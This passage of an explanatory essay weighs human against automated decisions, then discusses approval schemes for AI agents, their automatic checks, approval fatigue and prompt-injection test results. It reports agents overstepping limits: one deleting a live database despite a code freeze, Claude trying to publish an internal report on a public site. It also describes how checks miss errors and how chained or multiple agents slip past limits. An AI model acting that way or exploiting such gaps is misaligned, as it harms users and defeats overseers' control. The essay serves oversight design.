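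The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by the end of July 2026. Until December 2027, a loan applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

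### Reasons to keep a human who makes more mistakes

Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one. Clerks wrongly refuse 8 per cent of them, and a machine 5 per cent. Keeping the clerks therefore means wrongly refusing 300 more people. Preventable errors also wrong people, so anyone who defends keeping the clerks has to explain what benefit justifies those extra refusals.

Bail decisions can have much higher stakes than loan decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated from New York bail cases that an algorithm could reduce the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime. The estimate comes from a simulation, not a field test, but if it is even roughly right, many defendants were jailed because a human rather than an algorithm made the decision.

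One argument for having a human make the decision appeals to dignity. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that a judge should be someone who could be judged in turn. A human judge can be arrested and knows what a prison sentence would mean, while a machine can't be in the defendant's position, however accurate it is. This is persuasive for a criminal sentence, where the judge sees the defendant and has to face what the sentence will do, but much less so for a clerk who spends three minutes on a spreadsheet and never meets the applicant. Jailing someone by mistake also violates their dignity, and having a human judge may not make it easier to bear.

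Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, bases the case for human involvement on *individual justice*, the idea that each person deserves a decision on their own merits. SCHUFA's method illustrates the worry, because it predicts one person's behaviour from that of similar people. A clerk might learn that an applicant missed two payments while in hospital and decide not to count them. Schauer (2003) had already challenged this contrast between clerk and machine in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. The clerk also generalises, from a belief about people who miss payments because they are ill, and differs from the machine mainly in using a narrower group.

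The clerk still differs in being able to recognise a relevant fact that isn't on the form. But that freedom makes decisions inconsistent. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an insurance company that gave the same cases to several of its underwriters. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent. If loan officers vary as much, applications aren't decided on their merits either, because the result depends heavily on who opens the file.

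A human decision-maker also gives people someone to hold accountable. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that when a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict what it will do, so blaming either of them may be unfair. Putting a person in charge gives people someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. Elish (2019) coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand is arguably an example. Accountability doesn't require a person in every decision, because a legislature can make the company answer for its software. The SCHUFA ruling moved in that direction by placing duties on the agency that controls the score.

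A further argument, about legitimacy, applies to governments. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that good results are not enough to make the use of public power legitimate, because the people subject to it must also be able to understand how officials reach decisions and take part in the process. Rule by unelected experts would be objectionable for the same reason, even if the experts were usually right. But a large bureaucracy can be as hard to understand as an algorithm, and a parliament can authorise automated decisions by law, as Article 22 permits. Such a law confers less legitimacy if the legislators can't find out how the system decides. The argument also applies less to a private lender, whose clerks have no democratic mandate.

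The right to contest a decision is easier to reconcile with accuracy. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes a Colorado benefits system into which programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules. Claimants could not easily challenge these rules because they were hidden in code. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that letting people challenge automated decisions protects them and helps correct errors. But a right of appeal doesn't require a human to make the first decision, and it mostly benefits people with the time and confidence to use it.

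Huq (2020) opposes a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Human reviewers bring their own biases and inconsistency, so he suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A machine is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so about 10 per cent of the people it gives a 10 per cent risk of default do default. That would help applicants as a group, including those who never appeal. But calibration is an average over many people, so a calibrated system can still refuse OQ because her file contains someone else's debt. Analysing the same file more carefully won't reveal the error. Someone has to hear from her, check with the creditor and have the power to change the result.

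This is a good reason to have a person review refusals even when the machine makes fewer mistakes than clerks, because the reviewer receives information that the machine didn't have. It doesn't justify having a clerk make every decision. The other arguments can justify that in some cases, but they are strongest for decisions like criminal sentences, in which the state does something grave to a person who is present.

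### Whether machine decisions seem less fair

Experiments suggest that whether people see a machine's decision as fair depends on the task, although supporters of human decisions often argue that people will not accept it as fair. Lee (2018) asked people online about four workplace decisions, each made by either an algorithm or a manager. Participants rated the two as equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but thought the algorithm less fair at hiring people and evaluating their performance. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) also found that people thought algorithms less fair for personnel decisions, in four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a field experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants thought that an algorithm would ignore context and qualities that are hard to measure.

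Araujo, Helberger and colleagues (2020) surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands. Respondents often rated automated decisions about health, justice and the media as highly as those of human experts, or higher. But Yalcin and colleagues (2023) found in two experiments with 1,822 participants that people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, especially in emotionally complex cases. These results give a bank little reason to expect applicants to object strongly to an automated income check, but more reason to expect it if software judges their character.

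Hearings and explanations may make automated decisions seem fairer. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested both in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, where participants read descriptions of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants thought the AI proceedings were less fair overall, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. An AI judge that did both seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. That comparison is relevant to lending, where the human alternative is often a quick decision on paper with a standard letter. When the human judge also held a hearing and explained the decision, most of the AI judge's relative gain in perceived fairness disappeared.

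The same experiments complicate the dignity argument. Human judges had an advantage more because people believed they would be accurate and thorough than because people believed they would understand the litigant. The gap may therefore narrow if people come to think that machines are more accurate, even if the machines treat people the same way as before.

The style of an explanation seems to matter less than giving one at all. In a laboratory study of 19 people and online studies of 325 and 65, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed participants automated decisions about loans, insurance and jobs with different styles of explanation. The style affected judgements of fairness mainly when the same person could compare several, but a real applicant usually sees only one.

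Perceived fairness is an unreliable guide to actual fairness. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect was larger than the effect of being told it was biased against particular groups. A lender could therefore raise its fairness ratings by approving more loans, without reducing the bias. Most of these studies also used imagined decisions, and someone who has just lost a home because of a real one may feel differently.

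### Green's case against oversight rules

These arguments all assume that the human does something useful. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, because the policies assume that they can, governments feel able to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise reject.

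One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending in sentencing. The company kept its method secret, so Eric Loomis could not check how it had scored him. The court accepted this partly because judges would still use their own discretion and would receive written warnings about the score's limits.

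Green also discusses facial recognition in Detroit. In 2020 the city's police chief said that the software would misidentify people 95 to 97 per cent of the time if officers used only the software. The police relied on human checks to make it acceptable, but officers had arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, that January after a false match.

Green would keep human oversight, but before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public, democratic approval. This would move much of the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, also quotes him as saying that overseers are often on a tight schedule and have many cases to review.

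Some research suggests that he is too pessimistic about people. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9 points. An earlier study of the same hotline by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and that staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones.

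Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, even when other information cast doubt on it. This suggests that people don't defer to algorithms more than to experts, but it doesn't show that they catch errors, since they may defer too much to both.

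A randomised trial in Wisconsin supports Green's doubts more directly. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined bail hearings in which a judge received a risk score in some cases but not in others. The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. But following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, unlike in the New York simulation. The Wisconsin tool was a simple points score, whereas the New York study used a machine-learning model, so whether a judge does better than an algorithm may depend on the algorithm.

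The child welfare staff had information the algorithm lacked, because they had heard the caller describe the situation. The Detroit officers, like the Patriot crews, had little independent information. A law could therefore require that overseers have independent information, and the time and permission to act on it, instead of requiring only "human oversight".

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) treats human overseers as fallible and possibly biased, and recommends institutional safeguards such as limited terms, collective decisions and accountability to courts. This fits well with Green's proposal, because public approval of a system can't correct the false debt in one applicant's file, and a careful reviewer of individual files may never notice that the whole system is biased.

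### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about the same problem on a larger scale. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. In the reasoning she describes, which resembles the argument from preventable errors, refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had said elsewhere that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they decided less well.

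Executives at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

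Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He thought that automating more of these tasks would often be desirable and could save lives, but that society might need to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its successors with too little supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him on this (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). The Straits Times noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks (2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to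 'surrender' free will to AI*).

A few days later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is more specific than a slogan, but it doesn't show that the company will build anything differently. All of these companies sell systems that automate work, and Altman and Amodei both call handing society over to AI a terrible idea. They differ more in emphasis and in their trust of one another than in their stated principles.

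Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing works well for driving a car, where the passenger mostly wants to arrive safely, and for making laws, where accuracy can't replace consent. A loan decision is harder to classify, because the bank sees it as a task while the applicant experiences it as a use of power over their life. If machines decided every application for a loan, a job or a benefit, they would do a lot of governing without anyone having voted for it. Ball's warning is most plausible here, because each of those changes could be sensible by itself. Article 22 doesn't require anyone to classify the decision, because it applies whenever the effect on the person is serious enough.

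## Approval of actions by AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things, and carries them out with software tools. A loan application leads to one decision, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, most of them trivial. A single level of automation would not suit all these actions, because the user would have to either approve every file search or let the agent delete a database without asking.

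Builders therefore set authority action by action, mostly in four ways:

- an *allow-list* names actions that the agent may take without asking;
- an *approval prompt* stops the agent until the user agrees;
- an *automatic check* uses other software to approve or block an action in the user's place;
- a *spending limit* caps the money, time or number of steps the agent may use before it has to ask again.

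### How two products grant authority

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Users originally had to approve its commands and file changes. In August 2026 the company made a different arrangement, auto mode, the default for individual and team plans (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles each action:

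1. If the action only reads or searches files, or is on the user's allow-list, it goes ahead.
2. If it edits a file in the project folder, it also goes ahead, because version control keeps the earlier versions and the user can review the change.
3. A separate AI model checks everything else, including commands to the operating system and web requests. It gives a quick yes or no, then reconsiders whatever it flagged.
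4. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

The checking model receives the user's requests and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. By default it blocks more than 20 kinds of action, such as mass-deleting cloud storage and turning off logging.

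ChatGPT leaves more of the choice to the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps: always ask, ask only before making changes, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. The last is available only for some individual apps or accounts, not as a general setting. An action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Agents that companies build in ChatGPT need human approval by default for actions that change something, and administrators can restrict the details of an action (OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*). For instance, an administrator could let an agent send email only within the company.

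OpenAI has widened its agents' authority over money more slowly. Its 2025 web-browsing agent asked users to take over and enter their own payment details, and OpenAI trained it to decline banking transactions (OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*). In November 2026, OpenAI released a wallet that lets an agent pay without access to the card details (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026)). The user still reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026)). OpenAI expects that users will eventually delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026)). Users would then be giving a form of advance approval, as Inagaki suggested for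 emergencies.

### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written allow-list rules that let almost any command run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and change the command shown in one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Approving the command did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then ran its automatic check on the same commands.

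| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught only to 89.6 per cent. The testers also became less likely to reject dangerous commands as a session went on, a decline called *approval fatigue*. They rejected about 17 per cent early on, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

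The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Still, ordinary users would have to be several times as careful as the testers to match the check.

The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history.

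People also move from approval to monitoring as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, as Blockchain News reports. Experienced users may therefore be watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. But the product required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change may just be users taking a while to change the setting. The experienced group would also exclude people who disliked the agent, since they would have stopped using it long before 750 sessions.

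### A rule with five criteria

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, July 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which actions need approval when AI agents write, defend and test software. Three of its criteria are familiar: the consequences of an error, reversibility, and whether a competent person has time to review the action. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important and adds two other criteria.

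*Verifiability* is whether an independent check of the action exists. A test that a program either passes or fails is a good check. A second AI model is a weaker one, because it may share the agent's blind spots. Ghanem measures this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A checker that misses 60 per cent of the agent's errors but only 20 per cent of planted ones has a ratio of 3, so its record on planted errors greatly overstates how well it catches the agent's. Anthropic's check is itself a Claude model, so its ratio would be worth measuring.

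An action has *adversarial exposure* if an attacker can influence what the agent reads or if the action changes the safeguards. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them.

| Highest level allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Fast, automatic undo, minor consequences, a good independent check and little exposure to attackers |
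| Autonomy within set limits, with a veto and later review of a sample | Too urgent for human review, and either easy to undo or independently checkable; or only one condition for full autonomy fails |
| Approval of each action | Serious consequences or hard to undo, with enough time for review |
| Advice only | No good independent check, and either serious consequences or exposure to attackers |
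| Always a human decision | Changing the system's requirements, the agent's limits or the models; accepting the remaining risk; switching off a safeguard |

An action can fit two rows, and the rule doesn't settle which one applies. The stricter row is the safer choice.

Editing a file under version control usually has minor consequences and is quick to undo. If automated tests exist and the agent reads only the project's own files, full autonomy is acceptable. Without tests, one condition fails and the agent has to work within set limits. If it has also read web pages, the rule drops it straight to advice only, so a person would have to make the edit. That seems too strict for a change anyone can reverse in seconds. Ghanem would still require approval for some files, such as code that handles logins.

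**Emailing a customer.** Nobody can recall an email once the customer has read it, and there is normally time to review it before it is sent, so it needs approval. If the agent is answering an email from outside the company, an attacker may have written it, and no automatic test can show that the reply is right. The advice-only row then applies too, so the agent may draft the reply but a person has to send it.

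A production database is the live database that a company's customers depend on. Deleting it has serious consequences, and without a backup they are permanent. Usually only the owner knows whether anyone still needs the data, so the agent may recommend deletion but a person has to carry it out. If there were a tested backup and an automatic check showed that no program had used the database for 90 days, the agent could delete it once a person approved.

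Under the rule, each organisation decides what counts as a serious consequence or a good check, so two companies could apply it correctly and reach different levels of automation. The rule also calls for reviewers to form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, which is hard to arrange with an approval prompt because the prompt consists of the machine's proposal.

### How much agents differ under attack

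Exposure to attackers depends on the agent as well as the action. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or theft of sensitive data. The test used the versions of the agents available on 17 July 2026, including OpenAI's programming agent, Codex.

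| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

Automatic review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70 per cent, but the rate was still far higher than against Claude with no checks. An organisation that changes its agent's model should therefore reconsider which actions the agent may take without approval.

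All 720 attacks on each model failed, but this is weaker evidence of safety than the number suggests, because the attacks were ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios and attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If the scenarios are a fair sample, attacks could still succeed in up to 4 per cent of new ones. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had updated its automatic review before Anthropic published the results.

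### Roles, tiers and evidence of real approval

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the user's role over a whole task instead of grading single actions.

| User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and direction when the agent asks |
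| Approver | Deals with obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that a capable agent doesn't have to be autonomous, because the developer can choose any of these roles for the user. This helps with designing a product, but it doesn't settle which role a particular action requires. The user of a shopping agent might reasonably be an observer while it compares prices and an approver when it pays. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action, and how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting an inattentive user to get risky actions approved.

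*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts individual actions into four tiers by stakes and reversibility. In the first tier, the agent may act alone. In the second, it notifies the user, who can revoke the action, and in the third, it needs approval. The fourth tier covers catastrophic or irreversible actions, which the agent may not take unless several people authorise them. Reading a customer's order would be in the first tier, sending a standard reply in the second and issuing a refund in the third.

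Bahidika tried the scheme on 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Analysts had already graded each incident for the system's autonomy and the harm done, and Bahidika converted these grades into tiers.

| Autonomy of the system | Incidents | Incidents with tangible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 15 (15%) |
| Medium | 27 | 11 (41%) |
| High | 52 | 15 (29%) |

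Bahidika concludes that the scheme would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in the 26 cases with medium or high autonomy, because it would have forbidden the action or required several people to authorise it. The pilot can't support this conclusion, because it put every incident with tangible harm in the top tier on the grounds that harm had occurred, whereas a designer has to choose the tier beforehand. A reckless action that happened to do no damage went into the lowest tier. The pilot also didn't use reversibility, one of the scheme's two criteria. The paper's table puts the 15 low-autonomy cases in the fourth tier, but its discussion puts them in the second.

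Those 15 cases may be the most useful result. Bahidika defines low autonomy as a person approving each consequential action, so more than a third of the harmful incidents happened even though someone was supposed to be approving the system's actions.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 working draft for banks and other financial firms, proposes a standard record of how autonomous an agent is, where it works, which actions it may take and what contains it. Under the draft, a firm can't claim that people approve an agent's actions just because the software has an approval button. It needs logs showing that reviewers take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals reflexively, the agent moves up to the next autonomy tier, which is for agents that handle the whole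 task and ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard.

The draft also suggests planting wrong but harmless proposals and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Software would block any they approve. As in the simulator tests of drivers, 29 catches out of 29 would be good evidence of a catch rate of at least 90 per cent. Hsu and colleagues set no minimum rate and acknowledge that the thresholds need field testing. But by any reasonable standard, the testers who caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands were not providing real approval.

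### Making actions reversible

Designers can often avoid asking for approval by making the action easier to undo. A programming agent can propose a change on a separate copy of the code, leaving the main version alone until someone accepts it. A file system can move deleted files to a holding area, and an email program can wait ten minutes before sending. Ghanem gives the example of a security agent that blocks a suspicious internet address temporarily, so the block expires unless someone renews it.

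These measures work only if someone notices the error in time. A ten-minute delay on sending an email doesn't help at 3 a.m. if nobody is awake to cancel it. If a company takes a database snapshot (a complete copy) every midnight, restoring it after a deletion at 5 p.m. loses 17 hours of data. The company also has to practise restoring snapshots and make sure that the agent can't delete them.

During a publicised trial of an AI coding platform in 2025, the agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing (a code freeze). The company recovered the data from a platform snapshot, which, as Ghanem notes, protected the data when the instruction had not. The platform's builder then separated test data from live data automatically, made changes easier to undo, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

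Restoring a system from a snapshot cannot undo a disclosure. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, Anthropic could have deleted the page within a minute, but not any copies that strangers had already made.

Actions that affect other people are also hard to reverse. A company can send a correction after telling a customer that their flight is cancelled, but the customer may already have bought another ticket. In another example, from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, although it might have belonged to a colleague. That colleague hadn't agreed to the agent's settings and might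 not know whom to ask for help.

### Small steps that add up

A sequence of reversible actions can have an irreversible result. Suppose an agent is trying to reduce storage costs. It pauses the nightly backups and shortens the time that old backups are kept, both of which anyone can undo. A week later, after the last backup has expired, it deletes a database that looks unused. Someone reviewing only the deletion might assume that a backup still exists.

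Bahidika calls the general problem *tier laundering* and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends 25 small web requests. Each step may fall in a low tier, but together they can leak the whole file. Bahidika proposes keeping a running count of changes, outside contacts and sensitive files read, and requiring approval when a count passes a limit or the sequence matches a known pattern, but has not tested this. A low limit would bring back many of the prompts the tiers were meant to remove, and an attacker who knew the limit could stay below it.

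Spending is easier to control because the amounts can be added into one total. A limit of $50 per purchase still allows an agent to spend $2,000 in 40 purchases, so the user also needs a limit for the day or month. Hsu and colleagues list caps on the value, number and speed of transactions, as well as budgets for an agent's steps, time and spending in each session.

Several agents working together can get around the limits on each of them. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. None has the authority to do the whole job, but together they can, so the firm has to test them as one system. Claude Code's automatic check addresses part of this problem by treating a chain of linked commands as one action and by examining work both when one agent delegates it to another and when the results come back.

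### Fewer prompts or more?

Part of the case for fewer prompts is that they save time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Ghanem also argues that people given too many prompts will stop checking them, so reviewing a sample of well-contained actions would catch more errors than approving every action. He presents this as a hypothesis to test, but the falling rejection rate among Anthropic's testers supports the claim that people stop checking.

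An example with some invented numbers shows how far the argument goes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous.

| Who checks | Dangerous actions that get through | Time people spend |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive user, 3 seconds per action, catches 13.6% | 8.6 | 8 hours |
| Automatic check, misses 17% | 1.7 | Almost none |
| Careful user, 30 seconds per action, catches 95% | 0.5 | 83 hours |

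The automatic check is clearly better than an inattentive user. At the 0.4 per cent rate that Anthropic measured, it would also wrongly block about 40 safe actions, but the agent can usually find another way to continue.

Some approval prompts are worth keeping because the careful user does best. Few people would spend 83 hours approving commands, but 100 prompts for the riskiest actions would take only 50 minutes. Those prompts should cover actions that are hard to undo, that affect other people, or for which the user's consent is unclear, because the automatic check made most of its mistakes there. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A business that has never measured how well its automatic check works has reason to keep more prompts than Anthropic does.

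The content of approval prompts may matter as much as their number. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of requests to take a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a danger the user spotted, but they show that people read plans and disagree with them. A user who sees "delete the old customer database" in a plan has a better chance of stopping it than one who sees the equivalent command as the sixtieth prompt of the day. The agent may still depart from the plan, so the software has to ask again before any irreversible step the plan didn't mention.
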